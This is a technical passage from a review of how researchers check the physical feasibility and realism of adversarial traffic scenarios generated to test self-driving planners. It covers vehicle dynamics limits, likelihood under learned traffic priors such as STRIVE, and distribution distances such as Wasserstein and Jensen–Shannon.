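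In this model, each wheel rolls only in the direction it points, so the car cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. This rules out many paths that a search over positions alone would produce.

But the model's equations contain no tyre forces. In a curve, the sideways acceleration is $V\dot\psi = V^2\sin\beta/l_r$, which grows with the square of the speed. A car with 2.8 m between its axles, its centre of gravity halfway between them, and its front wheels turned 10° has a sideways acceleration of about 6.3 m/s² at 10 m/s. At 30 m/s, the model allows the same car to turn with a sideways acceleration of 56 m/s², almost six times gravity, which no road car can reach.

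Polack and colleagues had earlier compared the bicycle model with a much more detailed simulated car in curves of constant radius. They concluded that the model is valid only while the sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\,\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². For $\mu = 0.8$, the bound is 3.9 m/s². *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites this criterion as a way to decide when a planner needs a more complex model.

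Polack and colleagues enforce the bound by lowering the maximum wheel angle as speed rises. For the car above, their formula gives a limit of 6.3° at 10 m/s and 0.7° at 30 m/s. A generator that uses one maximum angle for all speeds lacks this protection.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) claims that every attack it generates is physically drivable because it optimises steering and acceleration, as AdvSim does, instead of positions. But much of the drivability comes from cost terms that penalise unrealistic steering, acceleration and jerk. These are added to the term that draws the adversary towards the ego vehicle, so a strong enough attack could outweigh them.

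### Tyre grip, jerk and actuators

Tyres can transmit only a limited force, and braking and turning draw on the same supply. With $a_x$ for acceleration along the car and $a_y$ for acceleration across it, the limit is

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g.$$

Engineers call this the friction circle. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) applies it with $\mu = 0.8$ for dry asphalt, which limits acceleration to about 7.8 m/s². *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) instead takes 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², as the theoretical maximum in curves, and its simulated car came close to that.

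A check that tests braking and turning separately can miss a violation. Braking at 7 m/s² and turning at 6 m/s² are each within the limit of 7.8 m/s², but doing both at once requires a total acceleration of 9.2 m/s².

The circle is a simplification. Polack and colleagues let their car brake at up to 8 m/s² but accelerate at only up to 6 m/s². *High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* (2017) instead samples a detailed vehicle model to find which combinations of acceleration are achievable, then approximates the achievable region with a few inequalities.

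Acceleration also takes time to build up, because brakes and steering do not respond instantly. The rate at which it changes is called jerk. In the equations above, the car reaches the requested acceleration $u_1$ immediately, but Polack and colleagues limit how fast the front wheel's angle can change, to 0.5 rad/s or about 29° per second. A generator that sets the wheel angle directly at every step can turn the wheel from 10° left to 10° right in a tenth of a second, about seven times faster than that limit.

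Many published limits on acceleration and jerk are lower than what a car can reach. Mammen and colleagues cap sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², which they describe as a limit for comfortable highway driving, and sideways jerk at 5 m/s³, citing ISO 11270. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also cap sideways acceleration at 3 m/s². Along the direction of travel, they cap acceleration at 7 m/s² and jerk at 12.65 m/s³. They call these physical feasibility bounds, but tyres on a dry road allow more than twice that sideways acceleration, so a motion labelled infeasible in such a study may only be harsh.

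### The limits applied to the cut-in

The adversary in the example moves $d = 3.5$ m sideways in $T = 1.5$ s. The gentlest way to do this, measured by peak acceleration, is to accelerate sideways at a constant rate for half the time and decelerate at the same rate for the other half. Each half covers $\tfrac12 a (T/2)^2 = aT^2/8$, so

$$d = \frac{aT^2}{4}, \qquad a = \frac{4d}{T^2}.$$

Any other way of completing the lane change in the same time has a higher peak acceleration. If the acceleration follows a sine wave, which is closer to smooth steering, the peak is $2\pi d/T^2$, or 57% above the minimum.

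| Time for 3.5 m | Lowest possible peak | Peak with smooth steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 14.0 m/s² | 22.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 6.2 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² |
| 2.2 s | 2.9 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | 0.9 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |

A complete lane change in one second is impossible. It needs at least 14 m/s², far above both 7.8 and 9.8.

The 1.5 s cut-in passes the grip check only in the most favourable case, where lateral acceleration peaks at 6.2 m/s². This uses about 80% of the grip on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.8$) and leaves enough to brake at up to 4.8 m/s² at the same time. It requires $\mu$ of at least 0.63, so the manoeuvre is impossible on snow or ice. With smooth steering, the peak is 9.8 m/s², which exceeds the limit for $\mu = 0.8$ and roughly equals the more generous limit of 1 g.

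The steering rate is also an obstacle. To finish in 1.5 s while staying within 7.8 m/s², the car would have to turn its front wheels at roughly 80° per second. At the 29° per second that Polack and colleagues allow, the shortest possible lane change takes about 1.85 s. Their limit is for a planner in normal driving, and a driver in an emergency may steer faster, so the cut-in isn't necessarily impossible, but it is at the edge of what a car can do.

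These figures assume that the adversary straightens out in the new lane. If it only has to hit something, it can skip the second half of the lane change and needs a lateral acceleration of $2d/T^2$, which is 3.1 m/s² for 1.5 s and 7.0 m/s² for one second. Both are within the grip limit. In the one-second version, the car would be moving sideways at 7 m/s when it reached the ego vehicle's path, and without a collision it would soon leave the road. A generator may not account for this. KING, for example, ends a run successfully as soon as the ego vehicle collides.

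Recorded driving is much gentler. In the roughly 44,600 German highway manoeuvres that Mammen and colleagues use, more than 99% of the cut-ins stay within 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. By the formula above, a car within this limit needs at least 2.2 s to move 3.5 m sideways. Depending on the direction, 96% to 100% of the cut-ins also stay within the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, and the two limits together raise the minimum to about 2.8 s. These times are lower bounds inferred from accelerations, not measured durations, and highway traffic is mostly faster than the example's 10 m/s. Still, they suggest that a lane change in 1.5 s is well outside normal driving.

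Lane-change durations from different sources may not be directly comparable, because the start and end can be defined differently. Mammen and colleagues measure from when the car has covered 5% of the sideways distance to when it has covered 95%. If the 1.5 s in the example were measured this way, the whole movement would take about 2.2 s and the lowest possible peak acceleration would fall to 2.9 m/s², which is within the comfort limit.

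### Thresholds on acceleration and jerk

Xiao and colleagues compute the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeds at least one of their three limits. On nuScenes, this share was 0.04% for their own generator, CARS; 12.94% for SafeSim, which guides a diffusion model; 36.39% for STRIVE; and 73.08% for a rule-based generator inspired by CAT. STRIVE also passes its motion through a bicycle model, so following that model evidently does not keep a car within these limits. Part of STRIVE's rate may come from the jerk limit, since setting a new acceleration at every step makes the acceleration jump between steps.

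Measuring violations by their share of time steps can make a short one look minor. The cut-in exceeds 3 m/s² for 1.5 s, or 19% of an eight-second scenario, while an impossible jump that lasts one step of 0.1 s counts for just over 1%. Xiao and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter test to the collisions that their main reference driver could have prevented. Of the 13 such collisions that SafeSim produced, none was free of violations, but eight had violations in at most 10% of their steps.

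Measurement noise causes the opposite error. Software usually computes jerk by differencing positions three times, dividing by the time step each time. With steps of 0.1 s, this multiplies an error in position by about a thousand. Xiao and colleagues estimate that positions accurate to a centimetre give an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³ even for a smoothly moving car, well above their limit of 12.65 m/s³. They smooth the positions over seven frames before differencing, but this 0.7 s window is almost half as long as the cut-in, so it probably also lowers some genuine peaks in jerk.

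Some recordings of real driving also fail these checks. In the data of Mammen and colleagues, 6.9% of the recorded cut-ins to the right violate the friction circle. Only 0.7% exceed 3 m/s² sideways, so the violations must come mostly from acceleration along the road, and they are presumably measurement errors. A generator's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and Mammen and colleagues compare the pass rate of generated motion with that of the recordings used to train the generator. For manoeuvres in which a car crosses several lanes to the left, 98.3% of the recordings passed the jerk check but only 76.6% of the generated versions did.

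A fixed threshold can also be wrong for some roads. When Xiao and colleagues tested CARS at German roundabouts, they first subtracted the sideways acceleration that the curve requires, because otherwise the check would have counted normal cornering as a violation.

Researchers disagree on whether high acceleration is a defect. Xiao and colleagues count it against a generator once it passes their limits. In the LD-Scene experiments, Peng and colleagues list the adversary's acceleration under attack strength, where higher is better. They list only the other vehicles' acceleration under realism, where lower is better. They count the LD-Scene adversary's score of 1.36 as an advantage over AdvSim's 0.90 and STRIVE's 0.88.

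In any case, such a figure cannot show whether the motion is physically possible. If it is an average in m/s² over the six-second scenario, a car that makes the 1.5 s cut-in at 6.2 m/s² and otherwise holds its speed would score about 1.6, and so could a car that brakes gently throughout.

### Off-road and collision checks

Other checks use the map and the positions of the vehicles. An off-road check tests whether the adversary's outline leaves the drivable area. It catches adversaries that reach the ego vehicle by crossing a pavement or a central reservation, which the bicycle model permits because it contains no map. It misses implausible driving on the road itself, such as driving on the wrong side. It can also raise false alarms when the map or the recorded outline is slightly off, as probably happened in the replayed nuPlan scenes. Some real crashes involve a vehicle leaving the road,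 and a strict check removes scenarios like these too.

A collision check on the background agents looks for crashes that do not involve the ego vehicle. It catches adversaries that drive through other vehicles on the way to their target, and background agents that hit each other because the traffic model is poor. It does not detect near misses, or an adversary that avoids a crash only because other vehicles give way.

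These checks can rank generators differently. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, LD-Scene's adversary left the road least often, in 12.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for AdvSim and 18.9% for STRIVE. But it hit vehicles other than the one under test in 4.9% of cases, while the other two did so in less than 1%.

The rankings also change between studies. Liu and colleagues report that the rate of traffic-rule violations, such as driving off the road, was 5.7% for AdvSim and 2.1% for STRIVE. Peng and colleagues found the opposite order. The two studies used different driving logs and implementations, and Liu and colleagues also removed some infeasible scenarios beforehand, using a bicycle model and rule checks.

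Plausibility also depends on whether a generator applies its checks as a filter or as penalties, which the reward for a collision can outweigh. *KG-ASG* (2026) describes attacks that succeed through off-road driving, lane violations or abnormal acceleration as false successes. Its rule checker covers the road layout, traffic signals, limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and collisions with other vehicles, and it lets at most one adversary hit the ego vehicle. The generator ranks only the candidates that pass, so it cannot gain attack strength by breaking one of these rules.

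### Feasible motion that makes no sense

A car can pass all the physical checks and still do something no sensible driver would do. Suppose the adversary makes a U-turn in front of oncoming traffic, with a radius of 6 m and a steady speed of 4 m/s, which takes just under five seconds. Its sideways acceleration is $4^2/6 \approx 2.7$ m/s², below even the comfort limit. If it takes a second to steer into the curve, the jerk is about 2.7 m/s³. On a road with four lanes, the car stays within the drivable area. By these measures the U-turn is far more acceptable than the sudden cut-in, even though a driver in a hurry might attempt the cut-in.

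Generators do produce such scenes. Peng and colleagues' examples for LD-Scene include U-turns and a car driving against traffic, all computed with a bicycle model. Hanselmann and colleagues found that head-on collisions were among the common types of failure KING provoked, despite its off-road check. A check on lane direction or right of way would reject some of these scenes. It would not reject a legal U-turn made when any driver would have waited, because judging the timing depends on how people behave in traffic.

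## Likelihood under a learned traffic model

Whether a driver would make a U-turn in front of oncoming traffic depends on driving habits, which vehicle models and maps don't contain. A traffic prior learns these habits from driving logs and assigns a probability density to every possible motion. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses this density to keep a scenario plausible while an algorithm searches for a crash. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* credits their generator, STRIVE, with introducing gradient-based adversarial search under a learned traffic prior.

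### From recorded traffic to a density

Developers cut driving logs into short scenes and split each scene into a past and a future. A network receives the past and the map, together written $s$, and outputs a density $p_\theta(b \mid s)$ over future motions $b$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the density it assigns to the recorded futures. Each past has only one recorded future, so the network has to learn the alternatives from similar scenes.

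The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a motion is

$$\text{NLL}(b \mid s) = -\log p_\theta(b \mid s),$$

with the natural logarithm. A higher NLL means a less expected motion, and an increase of 2.3 corresponds to a density ten times lower. In the search problem, the NLL can serve as the measure of implausibility $D(b, s)$.

Many networks build the density from several normal distributions, one for each thing the driver might do. Suppose that, just before the cut-in in the example, a model describes the adversary's sideways position $y$ in 1.5 s, in metres, by

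$$p(y) = 0.95\,\mathcal{N}(y;\, 0,\, 0.2^2) + 0.05\,\mathcal{N}(y;\, 1,\, 0.5^2).$$

The numbers are invented. The large component represents keeping the lane, and the small one represents a lane change, in which the car has typically moved about a metre sideways after 1.5 s. At $y = 3.5$ the density is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per metre, so the cut-in has an NLL of 15.7. The middle of the lane has a density of 1.9 per metre and an NLL of −0.6.

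The score depends on when the model makes its prediction. Half a second into a sudden lane change, the car is already moving sideways fast, and a good model assigns a high probability to its arriving in the next lane. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) reports this effect in two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a hard braking. One of the paper's measures of surprise peaked lower when the earlier and updated predictions were closer together in time.

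### STRIVE's traffic model

STRIVE uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which describes each vehicle's future by a latent vector, a list of 32 numbers. Training determines what these numbers mean. The model has three parts.

- The encoder sees the past and the recorded future, and outputs a distribution over latent vectors that could stand for that future.
- The decoder turns the latent vectors of all vehicles back into motion. Every half second it predicts each vehicle's acceleration and the change in its turning rate, taking the other vehicles into account, and passes the result through a kinematic bicycle model.
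- The prior network sees only the past and the map. For each vehicle $i$ it outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors, with mean $\mu^i$ and a separate standard deviation for each of the 32 numbers.

Training reduces the error of the decoded paths, penalises collisions, and pulls the encoder's distribution towards that of the prior network. The trained model generates ordinary traffic by decoding latent vectors drawn from the prior. Rempe and colleagues trained it on cars and trucks in nuScenes, using two seconds of past motion and six seconds of future motion.

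The NLL that they report is that of the adversary's latent vector $z$:

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac12 \sum_{k=1}^{32} \Big(\frac{z_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \log \sigma_k + 16 \log 2\pi.$$

For a given scene, only the first sum depends on what the adversary does. It measures how far the latent vector lies from the prior's mean, in standard deviations.

This differs from the density of the path itself. The decoder turns the 32 numbers into 24 accelerations, two for each of twelve steps, so many latent vectors can produce the same path. The path's density would have to combine the contributions of all of them.

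### The weight on the likely adversary

STRIVE starts from latent vectors that reproduce the recorded scene and changes those of all vehicles except the ego vehicle. To obtain gradients without access to the planner's internals, it represents the planner in the traffic model by a stand-in, which it keeps refitting to the planner's actual motion. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{init}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}.$$

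The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ draws vehicles towards the stand-in. With $d^i_t$ for the distance between them at time $t$, in metres,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i,t} \delta^i_t\,(d^i_t)^2, \qquad \delta^i_t = \frac{e^{-d^i_t}}{\sum_{j,u} e^{-d^j_u}}.$$

The weights $\delta$ sum to 1 and concentrate on whichever vehicle comes closest. A vehicle that stays 3 m further away gets a twentieth of the closest vehicle's weight. STRIVE therefore does not need to choose an adversary in advance, although it sets $\delta$ to zero for vehicles behind the planner to discourage deliberate rear-end collisions.

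The prior term penalises unlikely latent vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i\, \text{NLL}(z^i), \qquad \gamma^i = 1 - \sum_t \delta^i_t.$$

The initialisation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$ uses the same $\gamma^i$ to penalise distance from the starting latent vectors. The collision term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$ penalises simulated vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area.

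The factor $\gamma^i$ sets how strongly the prior restrains each vehicle. It is close to 1 for a distant vehicle and falls towards zero for the likely adversary. If there are ten simulated vehicles and the adversary's weight is 0.1, the other nine have an average weight of 0.99. If the adversary's NLL is 500 and each of the others has an NLL of 20, the adversary contributes $0.1 \times 500 / 10 = 5$ to the penalty and the others together contribute about 18. The adversary accounts for 74% of the scene's total NLL but only 22% of the penalty.

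In the software, the weight falls from 1 to 0.005, and the attack term counts double. With ten vehicles and the lowest weight, an extra 100 units of NLL adds only 0.05 to the adversary's loss. An adversary one metre from the stand-in can offset that by moving about 1.3 cm closer. The initialisation term also constrains the adversary, although its weight falls too, from 0.5 to 0.05.

Rempe and colleagues introduced the factor because their training data contained no collisions. With a large prior penalty, they found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the planner's vehicle, so they allowed the likely adversary to deviate from ordinary traffic behavior. The prior therefore constrains the adversary less than the other vehicles, even though the adversary's plausibility matters most.

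They also removed parts of the objective in turn. The table gives the average NLL in the 33 scenes where every version made a rule-based planner crash.

| Objective | Adversary's NLL | Other vehicles' NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 517.0 | 341.4 |
| Without the prior term | 502.9 | 474.2 |
| Without the initialisation term | 579.2 | 21.8 |
| Without the initialisation term and the factor $\gamma$ | 89.2 | −2.9 |

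Removing the prior term hardly changes the adversary's likelihood under the traffic model, but it makes the other vehicles' behavior less likely. Removing $\gamma$, so that the prior applies equally to all vehicles, lowers the adversary's negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 579.2 to 89.2.

That change lowered the collision rate only slightly, from 34.6% to 30.5% across all attacked scenes. The exemption for the adversary was therefore less necessary than the argument about collision-free data suggests, at least against this planner, which could not change lanes.

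### The comparison with the Bicycle baseline

To find out what the traffic model adds, Rempe and colleagues built a baseline called Bicycle, which is similar to AdvSim. It searches directly over the accelerations of one preselected adversary and penalises collisions with other vehicles, driving off the road and high acceleration. The figures below describe the adversary's driving up to the crash.

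| | STRIVE | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 323.4 | 962.9 |
| Acceleration | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Off-road collisions | 10.8% | 16.5% |

The ego vehicle replayed its recorded trajectory. Bicycle has no stand-in for the planner, so attacking a reactive planner would have taken several hours per scenario. The comparison also covers only the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a crash. STRIVE hit the replay ego in 43.7% of fewer than 500 scenes, so the comparison leaves out up to about 80 of its crashes, which may be more or less plausible than those included.

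The NLL comes from STRIVE's own traffic model, which favours STRIVE because Bicycle's output has no latent vectors. Rempe and colleagues had to search for latent vectors that reproduced Bicycle's paths, and the search gave far more weight to a close match than to a likely vector. A path that the decoder cannot easily produce may require an extreme latent vector, even if the path would seem normal to a human driver. Direct optimisation of the score probably explains little of the gap, since the prior term hardly affects the adversary.

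The comparison also lacks an NLL for recorded vehicles, which the table of objectives suggests would be high. Without the prior term, the bystanders' latent vectors should stay close to those fitted to the recording, yet their NLL is 474.2. The adversary's NLL under the complete objective is 517.0 in the same scenes. Either STRIVE's adversaries are nearly as ordinary as real cars, or fitting a latent vector to an exact path raises the NLL of any motion, real or artificial. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would also apply to Bicycle's 962.9.

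The other two figures don't depend on the traffic model, and they also favour STRIVE. Acceleration is the stronger evidence, because Bicycle explicitly penalises it and STRIVE does not. STRIVE's adversaries drove more gently than Bicycle's, but the ratio of the two NLLs is a poor measure of how much more plausible they were.

### Why a density is not a probability

A density is a probability per unit of something, so it can exceed 1 and its logarithm can be positive. This is why the bystanders in STRIVE can have a negative NLL, −2.9. The NLL gap of 639.5 between Bicycle and STRIVE corresponds to a density ratio of about $10^{278}$, which is far too large to confirm with driving logs.

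The NLL also depends on the units. If $y$ in the cut-in example were measured in centimetres instead of metres, every density would be 100 times lower and every NLL would rise by 4.6. For a path with 24 coordinates, the same change would add 110 to the NLL.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe the problem in terms of bins. To turn a density into a probability, one can divide the road into small bins, but the result then depends on the bin size, and the NLL grows without limit as the bins shrink. Even the most expected outcome gets a score above zero. Their remedy, which they call residual information, compares the observed outcome with the most likely one:

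$$h(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} p(x')}{p(x)}.$$

The bin size cancels out, and the most likely outcome scores zero. The cut-in scores 16.4 in metres and in centimetres.

Scores from different models still cannot be compared, because residual information depends on how many numbers describe the motion. For a single normally distributed number, a residual information of 16 corresponds to a value 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, and a deviation that large occurs about once in 66 million draws. For a latent vector of 32 such numbers, 16 is the average. STRIVE's densities also cannot be compared with the probabilities that CAT's predictor assigns to its candidate paths, because those probabilities depend on how finely the predictor divides the possible futures into candidates. This dependence carries over to their negative logarithms, such as the 5.3 for a candidate with a probability of 0.005.

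### The most likely motion is not a typical one

In the example of 32 numbers, the most likely latent vector is one that the model practically never produces. *SCOPED* (2025) notes that a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the mean, while almost all draws lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from it. For $d = 32$, this distance is 5.7. About 95% of draws lie between 4.3 and 7.0 standard deviations from the mean, and only one in 50,000 lies within 3.

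At each moment, a driver's most likely action may be to hold the exact centre of the lane at a constant speed. But real drivers drift and correct, so a driver who did this for a whole minute would be very unusual. An adversary that drives too smoothly can therefore have a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than any recorded car.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found a visible version of this effect in image generators. Their sampler, designed to find images of unusually high likelihood, produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no such images.

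A typicality test takes account of this by comparing a motion's NLL with the average NLL of the model's own draws, which is the entropy $H$. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies such a test to single images. For one motion it reads

$$T(b) = \big|\, \text{NLL}(b \mid s) - H(s) \,\big|.$$

A large $T$ means that the motion is either less expected than ordinary draws or suspiciously close to the most likely one.

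The test would probably not reverse the comparison between STRIVE and Bicycle, since both adversaries seem likely to score well above the average draw. It matters more for STRIVE's bystanders. After Rempe and colleagues removed the initialisation term, little except the prior term determined how those vehicles moved, and the prior term pulls them towards the mean. Their very low NLL therefore probably indicates that the traffic is bland rather than realistic.

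### Comparing a motion with other futures of the same scene

Ranks avoid some of these difficulties. A tester can draw a thousand futures for the adversary from the model, compute the NLL of each, and report the share with a higher NLL than the adversary's actual motion. This share lies between 0 and 1 whatever the units and the number of dimensions, and it accounts for some situations being less predictable than others.

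Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, apply a similar idea to risk instead of density. They measure risk by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a place and another arriving there. A network trained on highD, a set of German highway recordings, estimates how this time is distributed over the ways a given second of traffic could naturally continue. A user can then request a future at the 90th percentile of risk, the border of the most dangerous tenth. The percentile depends on the surrounding traffic, so a one-second gap that is ordinary in dense traffic can be extreme in sparse traffic.

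The generator came within five percentage points of the target in 1,422 of 1,440 requests. This success rate measures how well the generator hits its target on the network's scale, but not how accurate that scale is.

The percentile also depends only on the gap, not on how the vehicles came to be so close. If the ego vehicle in the example does not brake, the cut-in ends in a crash and the post-encroachment time is zero. Every other crash in that situation also scores zero, including one in which the adversary swerves across three lanes.

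### What the log leaves out

An adversary's motion usually lies in the tail of the learned density, where the model had few or no training examples. In the cut-in example, the lane-change component has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the model gives the car a one in 70 million chance of moving 3.5 m or more in 1.5 s. If the network had learned a standard deviation of 0.7 m, the chance would be one in 110,000. The probability depends as much on the shape of the distribution, and developers often choose a normal distribution for convenience rather than because lane changes follow one.

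Research on other kinds of data has found that learned densities are unreliable at recognising inputs unlike the training data, and sometimes rate them as more likely than familiar ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews three rival explanations: high density can lie outside the region where typical data fall, the model may have estimated the density badly, or superficial features may dominate the score. Smoothness could be such a feature in traffic, in which case an adversary that moves smoothly into the ego vehicle's path might score better than a human who makes a clumsy but common manoeuvre.

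Some realistic behaviour is rare in the log. STRIVE had difficulty making a parked car pull out, which Rempe and colleagues attribute to the rarity of that motion in the training data. Whole situations can also be rare. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) found in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* that fewer than 10% of nuScenes scenarios involve significant interaction between road users.

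The log is also biased in what follows a dangerous moment, because the drivers in it have almost always avoided a collision. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how this affects models that generate video of the road ahead. It gave each model one frame from shortly before the impact in each of 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, along with the path of the car carrying the camera. Two models trained on ordinary driving, Vista and GEM, often generated video in which the collision never happened. A model also trained on accident videos predicted the collisions more faithfully.

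These are video models and do not output an NLL for a trajectory. The third model also had the advantage of training on accident footage from the same collection as the test. Still, a trajectory model trained on similar logs could easily have the same bias and assign low density to the last half second of a real crash, as it does to an artefact.

There is little direct evidence on how trajectory models rate real near-misses. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied a learned predictor to the two Waymo events. In both, another driver had to brake or swerve. They treat the result as a proof of concept for detecting surprising behaviour, and two events are too few to show how real near-misses score in general.

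They also cite a formal ISO definition under which a near-crash must be unplanned by at least one party. Real conflicts therefore tend to involve surprise, and a plausible dangerous scenario should often have a fairly high NLL. A tester who sets the limit $\varepsilon$ low enough to exclude all surprising behaviour would also exclude many real crashes.

Adding dangerous scenes to the training data helps a model represent them, but it also changes what the density measures. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses about 10,000 recorded snippets of ordinary driving, 10,000 simulated dangerous ones and about 500 dangerous ones from real traffic, and none of the snippets contains a collision. A manoeuvre's density under such a mixture depends partly on how often the developers chose to simulate it.

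### Averages over vehicles and time

Averaging NLL over all the vehicles in a scene can hide an implausible adversary. If nine vehicles score 40 and the adversary scores 900, the average is 126, the same as in a scene where all ten vehicles behave slightly oddly. Averaging over time hides a brief jump in the same way. Rempe and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting the adversary separately from the other vehicles.

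Scoring each vehicle separately can miss coordination. STRIVE's prior treats the latent vectors of different vehicles as independent given the past. Suppose three cars box in the ego vehicle, each with a manoeuvre that drivers make once in a hundred such situations. The prior gives this combination the same likelihood as three unrelated manoeuvres of the same rarity, although drivers almost never cooperate to trap somebody. The decoder lets vehicles react to one another, but the NLL of the latent vectors does not measure whether their combined behaviour is plausible.

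### Judging scenarios with a separate model

Later generators often use the same model to propose a motion and to score its plausibility. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a system that selects the adversary's path using a score that combines the predictor's probability, the chance of an early collision and a penalty on jerk. In the experiments of *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), one DenseTNT predictor is the traffic prior for the new method and for every baseline except a rule-based one. Sharing a predictor makes comparing the search methods fairer. But if the predictor assigns too high a probability to some manoeuvre, all these methods can exploit the error, and a likelihood score from the same predictor would not reveal it.

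Researchers also test the traffic model before the attack. *SaFeR* (2026) reports that its traffic model outperformed the alternatives on the metrics of Waymo's Sim Agents challenge, which compare the motion, interactions and road use of simulated traffic with those of recorded traffic. The generator then uses the model as a prior when selecting adversarial behaviour. The score therefore describes ordinary simulated driving, and the attack may push the adversary into parts of the distribution that the metrics barely cover.

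*Adv-BMT* (2025) also cites Sim Agents results for its underlying model, but it measures the adversaries themselves too, by comparing their speeds and accelerations with recorded ones. The baselines were slightly more realistic than Adv-BMT on that comparison, so a good traffic model evidently does not guarantee realistic adversaries.

Researchers rarely seem to score finished adversaries by their likelihood under a separately trained model. Mammen and colleagues say that current evaluations of generated scenarios rely mainly on reconstruction error, visual plausibility and similarity to recorded distributions. A separate model, preferably one with a different design and trained on logs from other cities, would not share all of the generator's errors. To interpret its scores, the tester would also have to run it on the recorded vehicles in the same scenes and on real near-misses. If the near-misses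 scored as badly as the adversaries, a high NLL would indicate only that a situation is dangerous and rare. A model with a different design would have the same problem, because logs from any city contain very few crashes.

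## Comparison with recorded driving and with real crashes

Many studies measure how much the distribution of speeds or accelerations across all their generated scenarios differs from the distribution in recorded traffic. Unlike a likelihood, this score does not require a trained model, so it is not affected by a traffic model's errors. But it rates the whole set of scenarios rather than individual motions, and it depends on the recordings used for comparison, which are almost always of ordinary driving.

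### The Wasserstein distance

Suppose one may change the values in one set until they match the other set, at a cost equal to the size of each change. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible average cost. For single numbers, the cheapest way is to sort both sets and match them rank by rank. Jiang and colleagues, who use the distance to evaluate AnchorDrive, compute it for $n$ recorded values $x$ and $n$ generated values $y$ as

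$$\hat W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big|,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Here is the calculation for four invented accelerations from each set, in m/s², with braking as negative:

| Rank | Recorded | Generated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The differences add up to 6, so the distance is 6/4 = 1.5 m/s². It has the same unit as the data. If the generated car had braked at 2 m/s² instead of 6, the distance would be 0.5 m/s².

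Sorting discards the time and place of each value, so braking hard behind a queue counts the same as braking equally hard on an empty road. Researchers also usually compare each quantity separately, which ignores which values occurred together. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 6 m/s² exceeds the grip of its tyres, but a car that does one after the other can produce the same two lists of values.

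### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares histograms. Let $p_k$ be the share of recorded values in bin $k$, $q_k$ the share of generated values, and $m_k$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac12 \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac12 \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average histogram. Using the average keeps the result finite when a bin contains generated values but no recorded ones. The divergence is 0 for identical histograms and, with natural logarithms, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for histograms with no occupied bins in common.

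With bins 1 m/s² wide, half of the values in the example (the zeros) share a bin and the other half do not, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is half its maximum, about 0.35. It is still 0.35 if the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 6, because it depends only on whether values share a bin, while the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart they are. The divergence therefore changes with the choice of bins, and with a single bin from −10 to 10 m/s² it would be zero.

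Papers use the abbreviation JSD for two different quantities. Rowe and colleagues report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so that the values are not too close to zero. Their figure for CAT's adversaries, 0.187, corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.035. Liu and colleagues give values of up to 0.83 for what they call the divergence. With natural logarithms the divergence cannot exceed about 0.69, so they must have used base-2 logarithms or taken the square root. Figures from the two papers are not comparable.

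### How a short error disappears in the average

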